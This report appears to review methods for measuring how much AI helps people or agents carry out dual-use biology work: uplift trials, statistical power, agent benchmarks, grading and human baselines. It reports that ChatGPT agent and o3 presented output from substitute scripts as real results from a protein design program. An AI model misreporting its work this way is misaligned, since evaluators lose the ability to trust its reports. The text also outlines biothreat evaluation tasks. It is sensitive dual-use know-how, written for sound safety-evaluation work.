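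Most forecasters had expected far more participants to complete the core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the completion rates. The median forecast was 12% for beginners with only the internet and 27% for those with AI. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists, who presumably knew the work best, were furthest off at 30% and 40%, and their error was larger for AI users.

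The surprising result only slightly changed the forecasters' views of the wider danger. Parry and colleagues also asked them for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result, though most of those who answered again did not lower their estimates. They still regarded the trial as relevant, since their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%.

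### How many people a trial needs

The forecasters' two medians are 15 percentage points apart. Whether the trial could have detected an uplift of that size depends on its power, the chance that it will give a significant result when the AI really has an effect of a stated size. Researchers often aim for 80%. With C and A again as the success rates without and with the AI, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

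n = 7.85 × [C(1 − C) + A(1 − A)] ÷ (A − C)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, which can detect harm as well as benefit. The part in square brackets measures random variation in the two arms. Because the formula divides by the square of the uplift, detecting half the uplift requires about four times as many people.

With C at 6.6%, a 15-point rise makes A 21.6%:

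n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1693) ÷ 0.0225, or about 80 people per arm

A 5-point rise makes A 11.6%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1025) ÷ 0.0025, or about 515 people per arm

These numbers depend on how strict the statistical test is. Active Site used a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the two-sided one, while *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a P value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects.

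| Test, at 80% power | People per arm for a 15-point rise | People per arm for a 5-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, 5% level | 64 | 406 |
| Two-sided, 5% level | 80 | 515 |
| Two-sided, 0.5% level | 137 | 874 |

With about 76 people in each arm, Active Site could expect to detect the 15-point rise, but it would have detected a 5-point rise less than 30% of the time. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better, which excludes a gain of 15 points but includes one of 5. The null result is therefore good evidence against an effect as large as the forecasters expected, but weak evidence against a modest one. A modest effect could still matter. If only half of those who succeeded in a laboratory could repeat it elsewhere, a rise from 6.6% to 11.6% in the laboratory would raise successes elsewhere from about three to more than five per hundred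 attempts.

The stricter 0.5% level makes false positives less likely, which is sensible in a new field. In safety testing, however, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake, and a team that adopts the stricter level without recruiting more people is more likely to make it.

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power with 75 people per arm, assuming that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. From their pilot work, they expected 58.5% of control participants to manage the cloning and 42% the virus production, but the actual figures were 18% and 12%. They suggest that future teams run larger pilots or allow more time.

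An easier task would also reduce the number of participants needed. To detect a doubling of the control group's success rate, a team needs about 320 people per arm if that rate is 6.6% and about 40 if it is 30%.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller experiment shows the problem in an extreme form. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had only the internet, and the other five had both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Each participant had two attempts at a three-day procedure for making bacteria produce a harmless protein.

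On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished the procedure, compared with one of the five without. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for three and two of them, respectively. With groups this small, the final difference of one person is very weak evidence that the AI helped. If the AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to it half the time. For a significant result under a one-sided test at the 5% level, at least four more people would have had to finish in the AI group than in the control group.

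The staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap because even the control group had access to an expert. Active Site's participants, by contrast, worked without guidance.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and success is hard to measure. They would rather collect detailed observations of where an AI helps or misleads its users. In early sessions of the pilot, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A developer could act on that kind of observation without a P value. But a government deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs an estimate of how much the model helps, and observations of ten people can't provide one.

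They also recommend a procedure that very few people in the control group can complete, since a trial cannot show much benefit from AI on a task that everyone finishes anyway. That works if the AI group then succeeds often. Active Site's core tasks were hard enough, but almost everyone failed with AI too, so the trial lost most of its statistical power. A more promising suggestion from Los Alamos is to divide the procedure into segments that each participant can attempt even after failing the one before. Active Site let people attempt virus production only after they had maintained cells, so it learned less about that task than it could have. The segmented design measures each stage better, but it does not directly measure how many people would complete the whole procedure.

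### Trials whose product is a written plan

Most of the earlier trials involved no laboratory work. OpenAI's 2024 study compared people with and without GPT-4 on five written tasks covering the stages of a biological threat. Its 100 participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students. The biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI called the uplift mild at most.

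Experts gained more from GPT-4, but only they had a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of removing refusals.

A study from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, appeared in the same month. Its participants worked in teams and had much more time. According to OpenAI, the RAND researchers concluded that language models did not increase access to information about biological attacks at the time.

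In a 2025 trial that produced a very different result, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people, hired through outside contractors. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

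| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

These percentages are average marks, so a doubling does not mean that twice as many people succeeded. Anthropic reports that every participant, including those with Claude Opus 4, made at least one critical failure, so nobody succeeded by the strict standard.

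Anthropic had estimated from its analysis of the threat that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or a gain of 80 points would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the danger.

No model could have reached the upper limits. The control group scored 25%, so even a group that wrote perfect plans would have scored only four times as much, a gain of 75 points. By these figures, the trial could have provided reassurance, but it could not have shown that a model was dangerous. Anyone who sets a limit in advance should check that the best possible result could exceed it.

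Small groups are less of a problem here than at Los Alamos, because a mark out of 100 gives more information about each person than a pass or a fail. If the ± figures are standard deviations, which measure the spread among individuals, groups of nine are enough to reliably detect a difference of just under 20 points in the average mark, and the 38-point gain with Opus 4 is very unlikely to be chance. If they are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each average, the evidence is much weaker. Marks also depend on the grading scheme. Anthropic had run the trial for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and reported a ratio of 1.53 under a scheme that Deloitte had since updated.

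Few developers published anything comparable. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's July table of seven AI companies, lists this trial for Anthropic and no trials for the other six.

### Plans and laboratory work

Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models available to Active Site's participants that summer. In Active Site's trial, the AI arm did no better than the control arm on the main outcome, whereas the other trial found a large gain with the model. The two results are compatible, since Active Site's 0.24 to 2.62 confidence interval for the ratio of success rates just includes 2.53. More importantly, the trials measured different parts of the problem.

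Participants in a plan-writing trial can work on the dangerous subject itself because nobody builds anything. The plan can also cover the whole route to a weapon, including how someone would obtain materials and a place to work. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so its trial did not test whether AI helps people acquire them. A developer can also finish a two-day trial before releasing a model, so it is practical to compare several models under the same conditions.

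A laboratory trial can show whether the work succeeds, however convincing the plan was. Measuring whether cells survived takes much less judgement than grading an essay. Participants in a laboratory must also notice when something has gone wrong and decide what to ask next, often for weeks. In a plan-writing trial, a participant can get marks for a good paragraph from the AI without understanding it, so the trial doesn't test the tacit knowledge that the paragraph leaves out.

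Some trials fall between the two. For example, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices with and without AI on biology tasks done entirely at a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

Testers could also combine the two designs, using a harmless task. Both groups would write plans for the task, and skilled technicians would then follow each plan exactly, without knowing which group had written it. The marks would be a poor guide to danger if plans with higher marks failed as often as the rest. If those plans succeeded more often, this would be evidence that better plans help a competent person, but testers would still not know what a novice could do with them.

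## Building a test in which an agent works alone

People in an uplift trial decide for themselves which tools to use, how long to persist and when to start again. Someone building an autonomous evaluation must make most of these decisions before the first run, and each one affects the score. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (Paskov, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues from its authors' own tests that such choices materially change what a result implies about risk, and that evaluators often don't document them.

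### From a threat model to a chain of steps

The team starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they would have to do and what stops them today. The team then lists the steps in order and marks the ones an agent could attempt on a computer. For the brewing test, the steps might be choosing a recipe, calculating quantities, comparing suppliers and placing the orders. A step is worth testing if it currently holds people back, because testing an agent on something would-be attackers already find easy reveals little.

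Specialist biology software is one such obstacle, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). Users must pick the right program, prepare its inputs correctly and often write their own code. An agent could do much of this for them.

The team then chooses whether to test the whole chain or a segment of it. In a whole-chain test, the agent starts at the first step and must build on whatever it produces there. In a segment test, the testers supply a correct starting point and stop the agent early. Nearly all public tests in biology cover segments.

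ABC-Bench comes mainly from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. One of its three tasks is to design short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence, another is to write code for a laboratory robot to join them, and the third concerns the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. All three belong to one threat model, but each starts from materials the testers supply, so the agent never has to use its own output from an earlier task. Liu and colleagues also outline a longer chain of four steps, two of which resemble their existing tasks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* says that the tasks cover only part of the pathway and concludes that the models do not automate the whole pathway.

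RAND published two agent studies in 2026. In RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), agents designed DNA for a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, and wrote the procedures for using it. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could choose specialist software and get it to run. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents had to build such software themselves.

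The long-form virology tasks in Anthropic's system cards cover more of the process. The agent plans how someone would acquire a pathogen and writes out the laboratory work, but nobody carries it out. Evaluations in which the agent carries out the whole chain of steps come from cybersecurity. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent in 2025, it built a copy of a small online retailer's network, and the agent had to get from a single machine to the company's sensitive data.

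| Test | What the agent has to do | How much of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ABC-Bench | Three separate design and coding tasks | Segments, not linked |
| RAND, benchtop DNA | Design DNA and write the laboratory procedure | Segment, from design to synthesis |
| Lee and colleagues | Choose and run biological software | Segment, the first use of a tool |
| *ReproBAIT* | Rebuild published biological AI tools | Segment, the making of a tool |
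| Anthropic, long-form virology | Plan an acquisition and write the procedures | One long stage, on paper |
| OpenAI, online retailer | Break into a simulated network and take data | Whole chain, in simulation |

### Safe tasks that still tell models apart

A common way to make a task safe is to keep the method but apply it to a harmless subject. In RAND's benchtop study, eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were given two targets, a harmless protein that glows green and one gene segment of the influenza virus. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a University of Virginia account of the study, reports that four of the models refused every influenza request. Only the protein task gave any information about those four models' ability, and two of them refused it about half the time.

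The harmless version of a task may be easier than the real one. Lee and colleagues used both the same glowing protein and an influenza protein in one of their tasks. The data on the glowing protein are in one place, and the software comes with a tutorial on redesigning it, while the data on the influenza protein are spread over two databases. A team that tested agents only on the glowing protein would partly be measuring how well they adapt a tutorial.

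Testers can also ask for a result that already exists. They then know the right answer in advance, and a successful agent produces nothing new. In another of their tasks, Lee and colleagues gave agents a published paper and its code, with the tables of results removed, and asked them to recalculate some of the missing numbers.

*ReproBAIT* applies this idea to a much larger job. Each agent receives a scientific paper describing a biological AI tool and has to write and train its own version. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe the concern behind the test, which is that people who cannot get past the safeguards on an existing tool might have an agent modify it or build a harmful one. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the versions built by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, recovered 82% of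 the original tools' published performance on average, which matched or modestly exceeded the results of every other model SecureBio had tested.

That figure is impressive, but it is an average over tools. Every copy might have been somewhat worse than its original, or most might have been just as good while a few did not work at all. The difference would matter to someone who needs one particular tool. The figure should also be compared with how well a crude method would do. If a few lines of simple statistics already reached 70% of a tool's published performance, an agent that reached 82% would have added less than it seems.

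A task's difficulty needs as much thought as its safety. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer provide information about models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. RAND's benchtop task shows how quickly a task can stop being informative. Models released before GPT-5 consistently overlooked one small step in preparing the sequences, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met every criterion, so the task probably cannot separate the next two generations. Before relying on a new task, a team should try it on an old model and on the best one available. If both pass, or both fail completely, the task is unlikely to detect the next improvement.

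### Tools, harness and budget

An agent may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it a broken tool, and the score is the same either way. During the development of ABC-Bench, agents kept looking for a laboratory kit's manual but could not download it, although the human experts had easily found it online. Liu and colleagues put a copy in the agents' working folder. If they had looked only at the scores, they might have concluded that the models did not understand the procedure.

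Comparing harnesses is one way to catch such problems. Lee and colleagues ran all seven of their models in a simple loop that alternates reasoning with actions. For some tasks, they also ran selected models in Cursor's command-line agent, a commercial coding product. The quality of the web search tools differed greatly between models, but they found from the transcripts that this hardly mattered because the supplied files contained everything the agents needed.

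SecureBio had less control when it assessed ChatGPT agent for OpenAI in 2025. Its eight testers used a helpful-only version through the ordinary ChatGPT platform. The agent apparently changed partway through the assessment. It began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of working through long series of searches and code, and it scored lower than the older o3 model on the questions SecureBio was testing at the time. Testers who use a model through a live product should repeat some of the first tasks at the end to check whether the product has changed.

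The budget limits how long an agent can work and how much text it can produce. Lee and colleagues allowed four hours for each attempt and a maximum of 150 or 200 messages, depending on the software, and judged that an agent could comfortably finish within those limits. Liu and colleagues set each model to the highest reasoning effort its provider offered. The tester should count how many failed runs ended because they reached a limit. If there are many, a few runs with twice the budget will show whether the limit, rather than the model's ability, caused the failures.

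Writing better instructions for an agent is difficult. Lee and colleagues wrote up to four versions of each prompt, with increasing biological detail, to imitate users with increasing knowledge. The extra detail did not reliably help, and on one of the influenza tasks many models seemed to do worse with more detail. Liu and colleagues found that hints about method improved the scores of earlier models, but that later models did better with a simpler prompt. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that their added detail had little to do with the mistakes the agents were making. This is a good reason to write prompts after reading failed runs. It also means that an attacker with a biology degree may be no better than a novice at instructing an agent.

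### How many runs

Agents are inconsistent, so one run tells a tester very little. How much several runs can tell depends on simple arithmetic, which is least comforting when every run fails. If an agent fails n times in n independent runs, the highest success rate compatible with this, at one-sided 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At that rate, n failures in a row would happen by chance 5% of the time.

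| Runs, all of them failures | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An agent that has failed five times out of five might still succeed in almost half of its attempts. Liu et al. and Lee et al. both ran each task ten times. An agent that failed all ten could still have a success rate as high as 26%, at which a patient user would need about four attempts on average to succeed.

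Ruling out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 consecutive failures. That much testing would be excessive for many purposes, but a low success rate offers protection only if runs are expensive or good results are hard to recognise. A person who can afford 300 runs and recognise a good result has a 95% chance of getting at least one from an agent that succeeds 1% of the time.

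The same uncertainty applies to successes. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of 74%. The agent in the brewing example succeeded in seven runs out of ten, so its true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93% (a two-sided 95% interval).

Common statistical shortcuts can understate the uncertainty that comes from having few attempts. OpenAI calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing new samples from its attempts, and warns that this method can make the intervals too narrow when there are few attempts and the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. For example, if all five attempts failed, every new sample consists of five failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

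Repeating one task also misses the variation between tasks. After 299 failures on a single prompt, a tester can rule out a 1% success rate only for that prompt, with those tools and that budget, and another version of the task might be easier. It is usually better to spread a fixed number of runs over several versions, as Liu and colleagues did with up to ten variants of each task, unless the purpose is to establish the failure rate on one critical step.

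Which success rate a developer reports also matters. For its hacking exercises, OpenAI reports the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts would score 72% on this measure. The measure is sensible if an attacker can try repeatedly without being noticed, but it is misleading if the first failure would alert the defenders.

### Step scores and the whole chain

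Suppose that an agent has a 90% success rate at each of ten steps, and that success at one step doesn't affect success at the others. Its chance of completing the chain is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

An agent that scores 90% on each of ten steps, tested separately, would fail to complete the full chain about two times in three. To complete it 90% of the time, the agent would need to succeed at each step about 99% of the time.

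The 35% is uncertain because the steps may not be independent. Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time could form a chain that never succeeds, if a different step failed in each run, or one that succeeds 90% of the time, if the same few runs failed at every step. Segment tests cannot distinguish these cases. They also start each step from a correct input, whereas in a real chain a small flaw in the third step may not cause a failure until the eighth.

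Retries can change the result even more. An agent that notices every failure and gets one more try succeeds at each step 99% of the time, which raises the chain's success rate from 35% to 90%. If the agent notices only half of its failures, the chain succeeds 57% of the time. Raising the agent's success rate at every step from 90% to 95%, with no retries, gives 60%. An agent's ability to check its own work can therefore matter more than a considerable gain in skill, and a test that presents each step separately and allows one attempt will not measure that ability.

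Lee and colleagues found evidence of this when they read failed runs of the recalculation task. The agents generally approached the code sensibly and often described its purpose correctly, but failed because of a single misstep or small calculation error. The researchers believe, but did not test, that a diligent person asking follow-up questions could have prevented many of these failures, even without knowing the software. If so, the autonomous score understates what a person could do with the agent.

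### Partial credit and gates

A tester can give partial credit for each part of a task or require everything to be right. Liu and colleagues gave credit for each criterion an agent met. On the robot task, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90% over ten runs, with a reported standard error of 3 points. Nine perfect runs and one zero would also average 90%, but with a standard error of 10 points, so the model more likely lost a few marks in several runs. Whether those scripts would have worked depends on which marks it lost.

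Gates solve this problem. A gate is a requirement that an agent must meet to get any credit, and it belongs wherever a mistake would be a critical failure. In RAND's benchtop study, the older models missed a step that could have been added with a few lines of code, but without it the pieces of DNA would not have assembled correctly. Partial credit would have given those models most of the marks for a design that could not work. Lee and colleagues used a strict gate for their recalculation task, accepting a final figure only if it was within 0.01 of the correct one.

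With gates alone, however, every run of a hard task scores zero, the same problem that led Active Site to record partial progress. One remedy is to vary how much help the agent gets. In its simulated retailer, OpenAI ran each model 30 times with only the goal, 30 times with a rough plan, and 30 times with part of the code needed for the attack. No model completed the attack with the goal alone or with the plan, but all three completed it with high accuracy when given the code. OpenAI also recorded milestones and found that, without help, the models got little further than discovering two of the servers.

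These results show where the difficulty lies much better than a score of zero would. The milestones are only a rough guide, because OpenAI left out some necessary ones that its software could not reliably detect. A team that wants both kinds of information can report the gated result as the main one and the partial scores beside it, as long as it decides which mistakes are critical before seeing any runs.

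Marking schemes can also reward length. Claude Mythos 5 lost points on Anthropic's long-form virology tasks partly because its answers were shorter. When a written plan lacks a detail, the model may be unable to supply it, or it may be a detail the model would have supplied if asked. Graders can't tell which in an autonomous evaluation, because nobody asks follow-up questions. Testers can reduce the problem by stating in the prompt how much detail graders expect and by counting omissions separately from errors.

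### The human baseline

To judge whether an agent's score of 70% is alarming, a tester needs to know how well people do on the same task. For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with PhDs or equivalent experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and at least two years of programming. The experts received $200 per task and had up to five hours for each. They spent a total of 175 hours on the three tasks.

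The benchmark has two published versions. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that experts averaged 24% across all tasks and the best model, Grok 3, averaged 53%. For the 2026 version, they tested eight newer models, and every model that gave enough answers to be scored on a task beat the median expert. The average scores on the two construction tasks were as follows.

| | DNA design | Share of DNA design refused | Robot code |
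|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 33% | – | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 0% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% | 52% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 58% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 28% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 0% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 1% | 73% |

These scores leave out refused attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the 42% of DNA design attempts that it did not refuse. If refusals counted as failures, its score would be 42%, below both open-weight models in the table (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download). Excluding refusals can also bias the estimate of a model's ability, since it may refuse some variants of a task more readily than others.

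The gap between models and experts is very large, but part of it comes from the form of the test. Everyone had to solve the tasks by writing Python code. Biologists normally design DNA with specialized software or by hand, and some of the experts' mistakes were programming errors. Only 12 experts completed the design task, and only nine completed the robot task. They also worked from earlier instructions with more hints, and the researchers revised the robot task and its marking after collecting the experts' answers. The table is good evidence that agents are better than most such biologists at a coding version of the work, but weaker evidence that they are better at the work itself. The revisions to the test also make it hard to say how much of the progress since the 2025 version is due to the models.

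Liu and colleagues recommend that future baselines let people use their usual tools. Giving people and agents the same instructions is just as important, and Anthropic partly did this by running agents on the task from its virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview. PhD biologists are a reasonable comparison for a model that might replace an expert, but not for a threshold about novices.

An earlier model is a cheaper baseline than a group of experts, but the comparison can mislead if the tester chooses the questions badly. In its assessment of ChatGPT agent, SecureBio selected ten very difficult questions that depended mainly on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The agent may well have been better at such searches, but any model with different weaknesses from o3's would tend to beat o3 on questions that o3 usually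 got wrong, even if the two were equally good overall. A fair comparison would include questions chosen without regard to either model's results.

### Checks on what the agent reports

SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a protein design program, but the agent could not install or run it. The agent wrote substitute scripts and, according to OpenAI's system card, presented their output as real results from the program. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures. A grader who read only the final answer could have marked the task as done.

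The remedy is to mark the agent's actions rather than its claims. In the brewing test, the marking program should check the mock shop's records for the order, regardless of the agent's closing message. Lee and colleagues required each attempt at the recalculation task to produce a final figure and a file of the intermediate results, and their software checked both. An agent that guessed the figure or found it online would still have had to produce a correct file.

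Some shortcuts appear only in the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and every command it ran. An agent asked to rebuild a published tool might reproduce code it had memorised in training, and the finished tool would look the same as one it had worked out itself. *ReproBAIT* used AI agents to screen the transcripts for signs of memorisation. Nobody can read thousands of transcripts in full, so Lee and colleagues used software to pick out the ones worth reading. They also had a jury of three language models assess the agents' work, but they took their scores from fixed rules and treated the jury's verdicts as supplementary.

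The strictest check is to carry out the agent's plan in a laboratory, which is possible when the proxy task is harmless. ABC-Bench included three robot runs, for which a human assistant loaded scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high (called GPT-4o-mini-high in the 2025 version). Sequencing confirmed that the DNA was correct each time.

The model did better with the real robot than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that in simulation it did not always test its scripts, although it had the software to do so. In the laboratory, the assistant kept returning error messages until each script ran, so the result reflects an agent working with help. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

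RAND went further and tested a design in the laboratory. An agent running on o3 designed DNA for the glowing protein, and people synthesised and assembled the DNA and put it into bacteria, which glowed green under ultraviolet light. The agent's written procedure needed only minor changes. o3 was among the older models that consistently missed a step, but RAND reports that every model produced coherent designs in some attempts. The green bacteria show that such a design can work, but the repeated computer runs are a better guide to how often an agent produces one. Lee and colleagues did no laboratory work for their study of biological software. They checked that an agent had run the protein design program properly, but not whether the resulting proteins would function.

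## Giving people and agents the same task

Human uplift trials and autonomous evaluations usually differ in their tasks, scoring and time limits, as well as in who does the work, so any of these could explain a gap between their results. Several 2026 studies narrow the possibilities by giving people and models the same task, or by having people with different levels of expertise attempt it with the same model.

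### Biologists and an agent write the same protocol

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. The method is public but difficult. Anthropic also ran Claude Mythos Preview as an agent on the same task five times, to see whether a better harness and more tools would make up for what people failed to get out of the model. Graders marked every protocol out of 96 points and checked it for 18 possible critical failures.

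| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Six more biologists had only the internet, and their protocols were significantly worse than those of the Mythos Preview group.

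The agent averaged 0.3 fewer critical failures than the biologists using the same model, but the groups were too small to show that the difference is real. The agent's five protocols had between three and five critical failures each. If the biologists' counts had a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1.5 fewer failures for the agent to almost one more.

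The scores out of 96 look slightly better for the agent. Anthropic places the agent's protocols between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the Mythos Preview group. The weakest of the five runs did about as well as the middle of that group of twelve, and the strongest beat ten people. This doesn't establish that the agent was better, because even if four of the five runs had each beaten ten people, a standard rank-based test would give a P value of about 0.1.

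The conditions also differed. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three, and Anthropic warns that such differences may explain part of the results. The biologists with Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than those with the older Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 did notably worse on a biological design test in the same system card. If an extra day or chance differences in who was recruited can move the average by a whole failure, a gap of 0.3 is very weak evidence of a real difference.

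The biologists used the model with search and research tools, while the agent also had several specialist tools. The biologists may have contributed useful knowledge that the agent's better tools offset. Nobody tested a biologist who could hand work to the fully equipped agent, so the trial can't show how well the two would do together.

The trial does support the narrower conclusion that biologists did better with Mythos Preview than with the internet alone, and that the model without a person produced protocols roughly as good as those of a typical biologist using it. The second result matters for judging the risk because it suggests that a user with much less training could have obtained a similar protocol by asking the agent for one.

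No protocol was good enough to work as written. The best in the Mythos Preview group had two critical failures, and the agent's best had three. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable, but most protocols would still be unusable at around that level. If failures were independent and equally likely at all 18 points, only 15% of protocols from a group averaging 1.8 would have no failures, compared with about 1% at the agent's average of 4.0.

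The averages also don't show whether people and the agent failed at the same points. If they failed independently, a typical biologist and a typical agent run would share only about one critical failure (18 × 4.3/18 × 4.0/18), and someone who could pick the correct parts of each protocol could come close to a working one. If both failed at the same four points, combining the protocols wouldn't help. A large overlap seems likely, since the biologists had advice from the same model. Anthropic could measure the overlap without a new experiment by comparing the groups' failure rates at each of the 18 points.

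### When the person supplies the idea

In Anthropic's catastrophic-scenario test of Mythos Preview, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours each. The task was more open than the protocol task because participants had to choose an approach as well as work out the details. Anthropic calls it an uplift trial, but all ten participants had the model. Without a control arm, outside experts had to judge from the finished plans how much the model had helped.

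Anthropic would have considered the result notable if graders had found at least one plan that the model had substantially improved and that could credibly be carried out, and if the results had stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met that standard, and neither did the model's own attempts as an agent. Graders judged the results consistent with those of earlier models.

They also noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. An agent working alone can also choose a bad idea, but it doesn't get one from a user. So on an open task, the person affects the result before the model starts. Participants had less scope to do this in the protocol trial, because they all had the same goal and a published method to follow.

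### Novices on eight sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the data and evaluation company Scale AI, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. They also had models do the tasks on their own. The AI group could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

In the first part of the study, ten people with no scientific background, whose degrees were in subjects such as English and film, answered questions from six of the sets over two months. They alternated between using AI and using only the internet. This design compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability between people matter less. It could understate the benefit of AI if participants learned some biology from the models and used it on their next internet-only question. In the second part,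 47 other people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding and design tasks. Most completed one task in one condition, with up to 13 hours for the longest task.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). The ratio of the success rates is closer to 3.5. The gain is large by either measure, and it occurred with commercial models, though most users had no apparent trouble with the models' safeguards.

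On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without. On a DNA design task from ABC-Bench, they scored 78% with AI and 17% without. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. That comparison favors the novices, because on the question sets experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while novices had up to 90 minutes for most questions.

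The models often did better without the novices.

| Task set | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

The result on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that people add more on open-ended questions. The set had only 18 questions, so 27.8% is five correct answers and 21.1% is about four. Some participants also found the full questions online, which led the researchers to stop collecting answers early. The novices had up to four hours per question, while the models answered from a single prompt.

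Novices also outscored the average model on a long virology design exercise, but the conditions again differed. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and the researchers scored refusals as zero. The novices were given the key scientific paper, while the models had to find it themselves. Having the paper may also explain why AI made no significant difference to the novices' scores (53% with it and 58% without), since they had little left to search for.

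### Generalists, specialists and AI experts

Novices may fail to get a model's best work because they know little biology or because they are poor at using AI. In an exercise for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reduced the second problem by pairing each of six PhD-level biologists with a specialist in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours for a task with a harmless purpose, designing a strategy to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the disease or the crop's resistance to it, and the other three were general microbiologists.

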